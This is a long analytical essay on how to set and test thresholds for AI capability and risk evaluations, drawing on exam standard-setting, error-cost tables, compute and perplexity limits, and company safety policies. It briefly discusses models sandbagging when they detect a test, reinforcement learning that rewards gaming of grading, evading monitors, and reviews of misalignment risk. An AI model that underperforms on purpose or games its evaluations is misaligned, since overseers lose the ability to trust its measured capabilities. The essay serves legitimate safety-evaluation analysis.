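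A panel for a dangerous-capability test would have to imagine a model that is only just able to, say, guide a novice through making a pathogen. What people find hard is a poor guide to what such a model would get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, compared human and model accuracy across 19 types of question and found a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and the models did poorly at counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. The people and the models answered partly different questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

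Other methods start from test-takers instead of questions. In the borderline-group method, experts pick people they consider borderline, and that group's median score becomes the pass mark. In the contrasting-groups method, experts sort people into competent and not competent, and the pass mark goes where the two groups' score distributions cross. For AI, the groups could be models that helped novices in a realistic trial and models that didn't. This would tie the threshold to an outcome, but it requires some models to have the dangerous ability already, whereas an Angoff panel can set a threshold before any such model exists.

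### Would a second panel choose the same line?

British medical schools each set their own pass marks. In *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools*, Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues compared the marks that 19 schools set for 55 shared questions in 2013/14, and that 26 schools set for 60 shared questions the next year. The strictest and most lenient schools were 14.5 percentage points apart in the first year and 25 in the second. The middle half of schools spanned 5.7 and 6.5 points. In a survey beforehand, the schools' assessment leads had said that a gap of 4 points between the strictest and most lenient schools was the smallest that would matter educationally.

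Schools that were strict one year tended to be strict the next, with a correlation of 0.57, so the differences were not just noise. Neither the choice between the two main methods nor the time allowed per question had a detectable effect.

In Australia, Ward and colleagues compared nine schools' ratings of the same 49 questions. Four schools arrived at a pass mark of 50%, one at 55% and four at 60%. Schools with similar pass marks could still disagree about individual questions, since the correlation between two schools' ratings ranged from −0.12 to 0.63. One school's panel gave 39 of the 49 questions the same rating of 50%.

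US states set their own standards for which pupils count as "proficient". Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, place these standards on the scale of a national test, NAEP. If 70% of a state's pupils meet its standard, they look up the score that the top 70% of its pupils reach on NAEP. In the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) tables for reading at about age ten, Iowa's standard is at 197, below the level NAEP calls "Basic" (208), and Massachusetts's is at 242, above "Proficient" (238). Yee and Cramer warn that neither state is necessarily wrong, since states have different policy aims.

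*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a scheme for deciding whether a company should deploy an AI system, nevertheless conjectures that thresholds peer institutions set independently will "fall in a narrow band". If so, an industry could adopt common reference values. The paper proposes testing this by having several institutions set thresholds for the same artificial tasks, but nobody has done so yet.

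The exam results are a reason for doubt. In the scheme's pilot at a global bank, most measures had two thresholds five points apart. A system had to reach the outer threshold to be used at all and the inner one to be used without extra controls. Two fairly typical British medical schools could differ by more than five points. But the schools ran their panels in many ways, and a common procedure might reduce the difference.

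The conjecture can be refuted only if someone says in advance how narrow the band must be. It would also help to give half the institutions the same error rates and the same estimates of how bad each mistake is. If those institutions agreed and the others didn't, the disagreement would be mostly about facts and values rather than the procedure. Agreement alone would prove little, since every institution might pick 80% because it is a round number.

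Even a line that everyone accepts can affect some groups much more than others. Hope, Kluth and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools*, calculated that a pass mark that fails 5% of students at the highest-scoring schools would fail up to 40% at low-scoring ones. A common minimum for AI could similarly hold back many of one company's models and hardly any of another's. Regulators should know about such a gap before they adopt the minimum, even though it isn't an error if the difference in ability is real.

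### Choosing the line that costs least

A cut-off on a test of dangerous capabilities can be wrong in two ways, and moving it to reduce one kind of error increases the other. If π is the share of tested models that are dangerous (the base rate), the expected cost per model is

π × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

The best cut-off is the one that makes this sum smallest. Suppose a regulator has test scores for 200 models and knows from a separate, realistic trial that 20 of them are dangerous. The regulator flags every model that scores at or above the cut-off. All the numbers in this table are invented, and a false alarm costs 1 unit:

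| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed (of 20) | Harmless models flagged (of 180) | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Best cut-off if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | more than 30 |
| 50% | 1 | 30 | 31 | **40** | 5.3 to 30 |
| 60% | 4 | 14 | 18 | 54 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| 70% | 7 | 6 | **13** | 76 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| 80% | 12 | 2 | 14 | 122 | less than 0.8 |

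If both mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is 70%, even though it misses 7 of the 20 dangerous models. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off falls to 50%. The last column comes from comparing neighbouring rows. For example, lowering the cut-off from 60% to 50% catches three more dangerous models but adds 16 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 16/3, or about 5.3, times as bad as a false alarm.

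The base rate of dangerous models affects the best cut-off as much as the weight given to each kind of error. If only 2 of the 200 models were dangerous and the test's error rates stayed the same, the best cut-off would go back up to 70%, even if a miss still counted ten times more. A regulator who takes a cut-off from a group where dangerous models are common and applies it to one where they are rare is therefore implicitly changing how much a miss counts.

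In the contrasting-groups method, examiners who set the cut-off where the two distributions cross are also choosing how much harm to assign a miss relative to a false alarm, even if they never considered it. A dangerous model and a harmless one are equally likely to get the score at that point, so if 10% of models are dangerous, this cut-off minimises expected harm only if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm (0.9/0.1).

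The harm from a miss also depends on whether human reviewers catch the error afterwards. Ali and colleagues estimate the rate of harmful errors by multiplying the system's rate of unsupported statements by the share that reviewers fail to catch. If 1.6% of sentences are unsupported and reviewers catch 70% of those, about 0.5% of all sentences are errors that get through. If reviewers catch only 40%, the rate doubles to about 1%. Ali and colleagues suspect that the catch rate is below 70% and falls as the drafts get better, in which case improving the model would reduce harmful errors proportionally less than it reduces unsupported statements.

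The error counts are uncertain. One miss among 20 dangerous models is a miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. If the 50% cut-off's true miss rate were four in 20, its weighted error total would be 70 when a miss has a weight of 10, and the 40% cut-off's total could be lower. A regulator with so few known cases can rule out the worst cut-offs but can't choose precisely among the rest.

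### Luck near the line

*Standard setting*, a comparison of two exam methods, repeats the measurement theorist Kane's distinction between a standard, which is a boundary on true ability, and a passing score, which is a point on the scale of observed scores. The passing score doesn't match the standard exactly because any test uses only a sample of possible questions.

Suppose a rule requires a success rate of 80%, and a model's true rate is 78%. On 200 independent items, the model should get 156 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.78 × 0.22), or about 5.9. It needs 160 to pass, which is 0.7 standard deviations above its average, so it passes about 25% of the time. On 1,000 items it needs 800, which is 1.5 standard deviations above its average of 780, so it passes only about 6% of the time. A model with a true rate of 82% would still fail the 200-item test about one time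 in five.

Retakes make this worse. If a company can take the 200-item test five times, with new items each time, and report any pass, the 78% model has about a three-in-four chance of passing at least once. A rule therefore has to specify how many attempts count.

The wording of a threshold also matters. The 25% is approximate. More precisely, it is about 28% if a score of exactly 80% passes and 22% if it doesn't. This came up in the bank's pilot, where AI systems drafted credit memos. With Google's Gemini 2.5, the checking step picked up 80% of the bank's policy requirements, but the inner threshold was "above 80%". Read literally, the rule allowed the system only with extra controls. The bank hadn't recorded how many items it graded. Ali and colleagues call the distinction "meaningless" without a confidence interval and say the right response is to grade more items.

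Their formula for how many items to grade is

n ≥ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the expected score and δ is the difference the test has to detect. For a score near 85% and a difference of five points, it gives 196 items. Detecting the two-point difference between 78% and 80% would take about 1,650.

Evaluators can also apply the threshold to the cautious end of the confidence interval, as Ali and colleagues recommend. A model would then have to score about 85% on 200 items, or 82% on 1,000, to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 80%. This gives companies a reason to run larger tests. For a danger threshold, the cautious end is the upper one, so a regulator would flag a model unless the upper end was below the threshold. Using either end means accepting more of one kind of error to reduce the other, so the choice should depend on how bad each error would be.

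All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and for the best 12 models the correlation within groups was between 0.09 and 0.20. At 0.20, the 544 questions provide as much information as 340 independent ones. The choice of prompt wording and judge also adds variance.

### What a clean record proves

Some requirements concern failures so rare that a test may not produce any. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

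| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

To show that an AI agent leaks confidential data less than once in 1,000 tasks, a company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a leak. If one trial produces a leak, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total. A test of 200 tasks would be nearly useless, because an agent that leaks data at a rate of exactly one in 1,000 tasks would complete it without a leak 82% of the time.

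Testing alone can't support the strictest limits. Koessler and colleagues cite an aviation limit of less than one failure in a billion flight-hours. By the same rule, showing that this limit is met would take three billion flight-hours without a failure. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. An attacker looks for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, so 3,000 ordinary requests without a failure show little about how the system behaves under attack.

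### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure how consistently models get easy questions right. They ran each question six times on 18 models. From the results, they estimated how often a model that answered each of the four variants in a group four times would get all 16 answers right. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they would get all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups.

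Some drop is inevitable. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models do better than that because their mistakes are concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

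Now suppose a rule requires 90%, and apply it to their results:

| What must reach 90% | Models that pass (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Groups with at least one right answer out of 16 | 18 |
| Single answers that are right | 12 |
| Groups with all 16 answers right | 1 |
| The same, using the lower end of the 95% interval | 0 |

The one model that passes the third version, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, give or take 4.3 points.

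The right rule depends on what people will use the model for. If a person checks each answer and can ask again, accuracy on a single try may be enough. A company that uses the model to process thousands of invoices without checking the results needs consistency. For dangerous capabilities, the relevant measure is often whether the model succeeds at least once in many tries, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that writes a working attack only 10% of the time has an 81% chance of producing at least one in 16 tries.

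Refusals need a scoring rule too. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless. Counting them as correct would raise the all-16 score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4%. A refusal also counts as a failure on a test of whether a model can help with an attack, but there it makes the model look safer. It is also weak evidence of what the model could do once someone got around its safeguards.

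The 90% line is only an illustration, and the benchmark doesn't show that it would be a sensible requirement. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to everyday questions. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right on one try, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated tries, so we don't know how many groups a person would get entirely right.

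### Who should decide what a mistake costs?

Testing can measure how many errors of each kind a cut-off produces but, as with the melanoma app, not how serious one kind is relative to the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even using a single ratio for this is contested, since for the app it means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. The acceptable level of performance also depends on the app's role. The app should do better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-ups, but a lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

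In the bank's pilot, the choice of weights changed which model ranked first. When Ali and colleagues weighted all the measures of credit-memo quality equally, Meta's Llama 4 scored higher than Gemini 2.5, by 2.59 to 2.45. When they gave more weight to avoiding unsupported statements and to accurate citations, Gemini led by 2.62 to 2.37. They want the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department to agree on thresholds and weights before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to favour a particular model. Writing the thresholds down also revealed that the bank had recorded a pair of them the wrong way round.

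All three of those parties work for the company. That may be acceptable for a credit memo, where the bank bears much of the cost of a mistake. It is a weaker arrangement for dangerous capabilities, because a false alarm delays the developer's release, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. The developer therefore has a reason to give misses too little weight.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of just checking the ones a company has chosen. That would reduce the conflict of interest, especially if auditors also depended less on the companies for payment, as the paper also recommends. But expertise in testing doesn't give an auditor any special authority to decide how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one attack. When the risks are to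 the public, a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, has a better claim to make that decision. Evaluators could report the error counts for several cut-offs, and the legislature or regulator could then choose a cut-off and publish its reasons.

The people deciding don't have to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the invented table, 50% is the best cut-off whether a miss is 6 or 25 times as bad. They can also use the table to work out what ratio a cut-off implies. A regulator who chose 70% would be treating a miss as less than three times as bad as a false alarm, and anyone who thought that ratio was too low could object.

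People can object to a line only if they know where it is and when it moves. In 2024 Oklahoma reported that the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen by 24 points since 2022. According to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*, officials hadn't revealed that the state had lowered its standards. A news organisation obtained records showing that, under the old standards, the 2024 scores would have been the same as the previous year's or slightly lower.

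## Whether compute and capability thresholds track the risks they stand for

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed compute threshold that once covered the strongest models can later miss some of them. Capability thresholds avoid that problem because they are based on what a model can do, but they need evidence that links test results to harm.

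### The legal lines on compute

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

Two American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the risks of their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company that breaks its own framework can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. So these laws use compute to decide which developers have to explain and manage their risks, not which models are too dangerous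 to release.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability. The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's very strongest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

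### How fast the line drifts

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate holds, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations is 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ:

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
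| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with about 3% of the compute and stay below both the American and European thresholds.

机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. That would make up for about 15 months of drift at sixfold yearly gains (log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years), or about 25 months at threefold gains. Either way, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more models that are harmless by the standards of the day.

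The sixfold figure may not apply to every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A small developer might therefore take longer than the table suggests to reach a given capability while staying below the compute threshold.

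### Compute as a first filter

Compute may still be good enough as a first filter, since other criteria are applied afterwards and false alarms do little harm. A dangerous model that the filter missed would count against it.

Anthropic's disclosure nearly provides one, but a model can advance the frontier in, say, writing or mathematics without being dangerous. Anthropic hasn't said which models were below the threshold. A regulator could settle the question by comparing each model's training compute with its results on tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers have both figures and could supply them in confidence.

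The 10²⁶ filter seems unlikely to keep working, even if it has missed nothing so far. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without limiting the pace of its research or ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total research compute might therefore be a better filter than its largest training run, though this would need testing too.

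### Thresholds in company policies

Most company frameworks don't define their thresholds precisely enough to test. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company could be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

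Anthropic has since moved further from fixed commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause.

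Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The new version emphasizes published risk reports and outside review of them. A personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people, but notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

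According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's policy still named two biological thresholds in April 2026 but didn't say in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed either one. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold, which concerns help with known types of weapon. The upper threshold, read literally, already applied to many models, but Anthropic said this reading didn't match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

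Dropping a numerical threshold that nobody can defend is more honest than keeping it, but without the number, no test result can show that the company was wrong. California law adds to the problem by penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks rather than for missing a shared minimum, so a company with vaguer thresholds takes on less legal risk.

Companies have dealt with some of the uncertainty by acting before they had proof that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the lower biological threshold after the company failed to rule this out. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" risk in biology without definitive evidence. Both companies accepted a possible false positive to avoid a false negative, which they could do without knowing exactly where the threshold was.

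### Expected harm as a common scale

Anterola and colleagues try to compare the companies' thresholds for misuse by converting them into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, added up over all types of attack. This total is then multiplied by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface and lower if the developer restricts access. For open weights, which anyone can download and modify, the factor can exceed 1.

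Their baseline for phishing and account takeover assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. As an invented example, if AI raised attempts to 88 million and the success rate to 12%, expected harm would be $105.6 billion, of which AI would account for $25.6 billion.

Researchers estimate, using their own inputs, that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep that harm below $1 billion a year, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1/67.9).

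These figures are much less certain than they look. The paper adjusts its baselines for ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of global cybercrime damage with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its exposure factors have no source, and it assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the two least sophisticated tiers of attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The $1 billion limit is also a poor match for a yearly total, because it comes from SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident.

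They rely only on the conclusion that damage from public access exceeds $1 billion. That conclusion is fairly safe within the model, because it would fail only if they had overstated AI's effect 68-fold, or about 14-fold if cybercrime damage is at the low end of its range. Their conclusion about restricted access is much less secure.

### A cyber threshold that doesn't need the dollar figures

The minimum threshold they actually propose for cyberattacks rests on a test. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026:

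| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered no required response under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. The proposed minimum would have required both companies to respond. This is good evidence that common thresholds would change what companies do, but not that this threshold is set at the right level.

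The rule lets one lucky run decide the result, which Anterola and colleagues meant to prevent by requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. The lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. With one success in ten, it is about 0.3%.

Ten runs can also miss a capable model. A model that completes the attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten (0.9¹⁰). With 30 runs the chance falls to 4%. Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures don't support the paper's table entry of a success rate below 5%, because they are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

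Results also depend on the token budget. Success rates rose steadily between 10 million and 100 million tokens with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails within the budget might succeed with a larger one. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but an attacker doesn't have to keep to it. Attacking a simulated network is closer to a real attack than answering a quiz is, but nobody has shown how well success on it predicts success against companies that are defending themselves.

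### Why biology doesn't yet have a number

The same method gives no usable figure for biological weapons. Researchers can at least check the cyber inputs against breach reports and crime statistics. But there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks, so all three inputs would be expert estimates that nobody can check.

The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the probabilities of success at each to get the overall chance of success. Some stages depend mainly on information, while others depend on materials, equipment or practical skills that are hard to learn from text. If an attacker already has an 80% chance of completing a stage, even perfect help with it can raise the overall chance by a factor of at most 1.25. If the chance is 5%, the maximum is 20. So a model that greatly improves planning may add little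 risk, while modest help at a bottleneck could add a lot.

The practical barriers may be easier to overcome than they appear, because an attacker can sometimes choose among several routes. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³). Laboratory automation and specialised design tools could also weaken these barriers over time.

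Most benchmarks measure the stages where information matters. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, human experts score about 22%. Several recent models have scored well above that, but direct tests of uplift tell a less consistent story. In Anthropic's trials, experts wrote protocols with and without a model, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that a doubling of their scores would be a warning sign:

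| Model | Virology test | Result of the uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 35% | 1.82 times the score without the model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors |

The benchmark score rose with each model, while the measured help rose and then apparently fell. All three models would have crossed a threshold set at expert level on the virology test, but neither of the two with a reported figure on the uplift trial would have crossed a threshold of 2 there. Later models show a similar gap. GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on the virology test, but OpenAI still described its biological uplift as "modest".

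Three models from one company are too few to show that the benchmark is a bad proxy. The trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals for them, so both the difference between 1.82 and 1.97 and the later drop could be chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was in a trial and performed below its ability. The trials graded written protocols, and writing a protocol is still different from carrying it out in a laboratory.

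A controlled test by the RAND Corporation in 2024 compared attack plans from teams that had an AI model and the internet with plans from teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in viability. The test covered early models and plans on paper. A trial that finds no significant difference may also have been too small to detect one, so it can't establish that a model is safe unless its designers report how large an effect it could have missed.

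The paper describes the threshold it would recommend if the data were available. This threshold would apply if AI raised the estimated chance of a successful attack by an agreed factor, such as two, with the increase concentrated at the practical bottlenecks. The last condition is necessary because the overall chance is the product of the chances of success at each stage. A model that doubled the chance at the planning stage alone would double the overall chance, however unlikely success was at the later stages.

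To find out whether a cheaper benchmark could stand in for such a threshold, researchers would need to randomly assign novices to several models and have them carry out harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills. They would then compare each model's uplift with its benchmark score. Using five or six models from different companies would test the proxy better than one very large trial of a single model.

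### A speed limit for automated AI research

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues look in three companies' existing policies for a minimum that all three have in effect accepted, and don't estimate harm. The minimum they arrive at is a model that causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its designers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, which matters because tests in this area quickly become too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, 2026) also finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

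On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude models gained 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a trend of 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161, which is 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the trend, which is below the threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

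The five-times rule is supposed to match Anthropic's own threshold, which concerns progress at double the normal rate for a year. Both produce an extra year's worth of progress: (2 − 1) × 12 months under Anthropic's threshold and (5 − 1) × 3 months under the five-times rule. But they match only at those exact rates and durations. Progress at 2.5 times the normal rate for a year would produce 18 extra months of progress without ever crossing the five-times line.

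Something like that may already have happened. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored 186.3. That is about 41 points more than Opus 4.5 scored a year earlier, a gain roughly 2.5 times the old trend. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's scores have shifted a little between publications (Claude 3.7 Sonnet has gone from about 138 to 140.5). Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the speed-up. Still, a minimum requirement is weak if a company could meet it throughout such a year.

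The rule also triggers late. A model's score reflects research that people and earlier models did before it existed, so any acceleration the new model causes will show up only in its successors' scores. A company could delay detection further by holding back a release, unless outside auditors could test its internal models.

### Would anyone notice a higher risk?

A threshold on risk is useful only if the company's methods would detect a risk above it. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined this. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend (misalignment).

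METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In threshold terms, the false-negative rate is unknown. Limited capabilities will also provide less reassurance as the models improve.

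Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by having a separate team train models with known faults and counting how many of the faults its evaluators found. If they found the faults in all of 30 such models, the miss rate would probably be below 10%, provided the planted faults resembled real ones. Hidden faults that arise on their own could be harder to find, so even a perfect result would be only partial evidence.

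Outside reviewers' conclusions also depend on how much of the evidence they can see. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and think only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

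### Perplexity as a replacement for compute

Pachocki's proposal to base common limits partly on perplexity could address the drift in compute thresholds, because a more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity even if compute stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, and unlike most benchmarks, it has continued to separate new models from old ones. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Kaplan, who agrees that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute".

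There may be little time to test the idea. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trends to OpenAI's published figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old pace, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

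Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. The figures that 机器之心 reports from his post include a case where a limit would have stopped the wrong model:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is stronger) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

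Loss tracks capability much better among Anthropic's recent models. The same account gives the loss and capability score for seven models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss had the higher capability score. So loss can rank one company's models well over a short period, perhaps because their later training was similar. But a limit based on loss would have to work across companies and over years, during which reinforcement learning methods will change.

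Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75%. If that applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would transfer exactly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods it still allowed. In that case the cap would slow progress by less than half.

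The second objection is that developers could game the measure by making a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product. They could, for example, change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or test on text in an unusual format. An auditor could specify the test text but would find it harder to judge whether a developer had a legitimate reason for its training schedule. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by hiding it. But a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results.

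Kaplan also objects that limits on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can reward models for gaming their grading. He offers some evidence from four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. On an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, scores fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested.

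The comparison also doesn't test light against heavy reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, which is what a cap would affect. It does suggest that stronger pretrained models are easier to align, but OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a model's capability once all training is finished, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica likewise argues that the share of development work that AI does and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

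### Data that could test a perplexity limit

Five kinds of evidence would help to show whether a limit on loss was worth adopting:

1. **Comparable scores.** An outside body could run several companies' pretrained models on the same unpublished text and score them per character, so that the way each model splits up text doesn't matter.
2. **The spread of danger at a given loss.** For each pretrained model, companies could report results on dangerous-capability tests after different amounts of reinforcement learning. If models with the same loss fell on both sides of a danger threshold, loss couldn't serve as a limit by itself.
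3. **Predictions made in advance.** Supporters could write down which abilities they expect at 0.70 and which they don't, then compare these with what the next models can do.
4. **A gaming exercise.** A team inside each company could try to raise the measured loss without weakening the final model. OpenAI's unreleased November model is only 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model, so a trick worth 0.03 could hide the whole difference.
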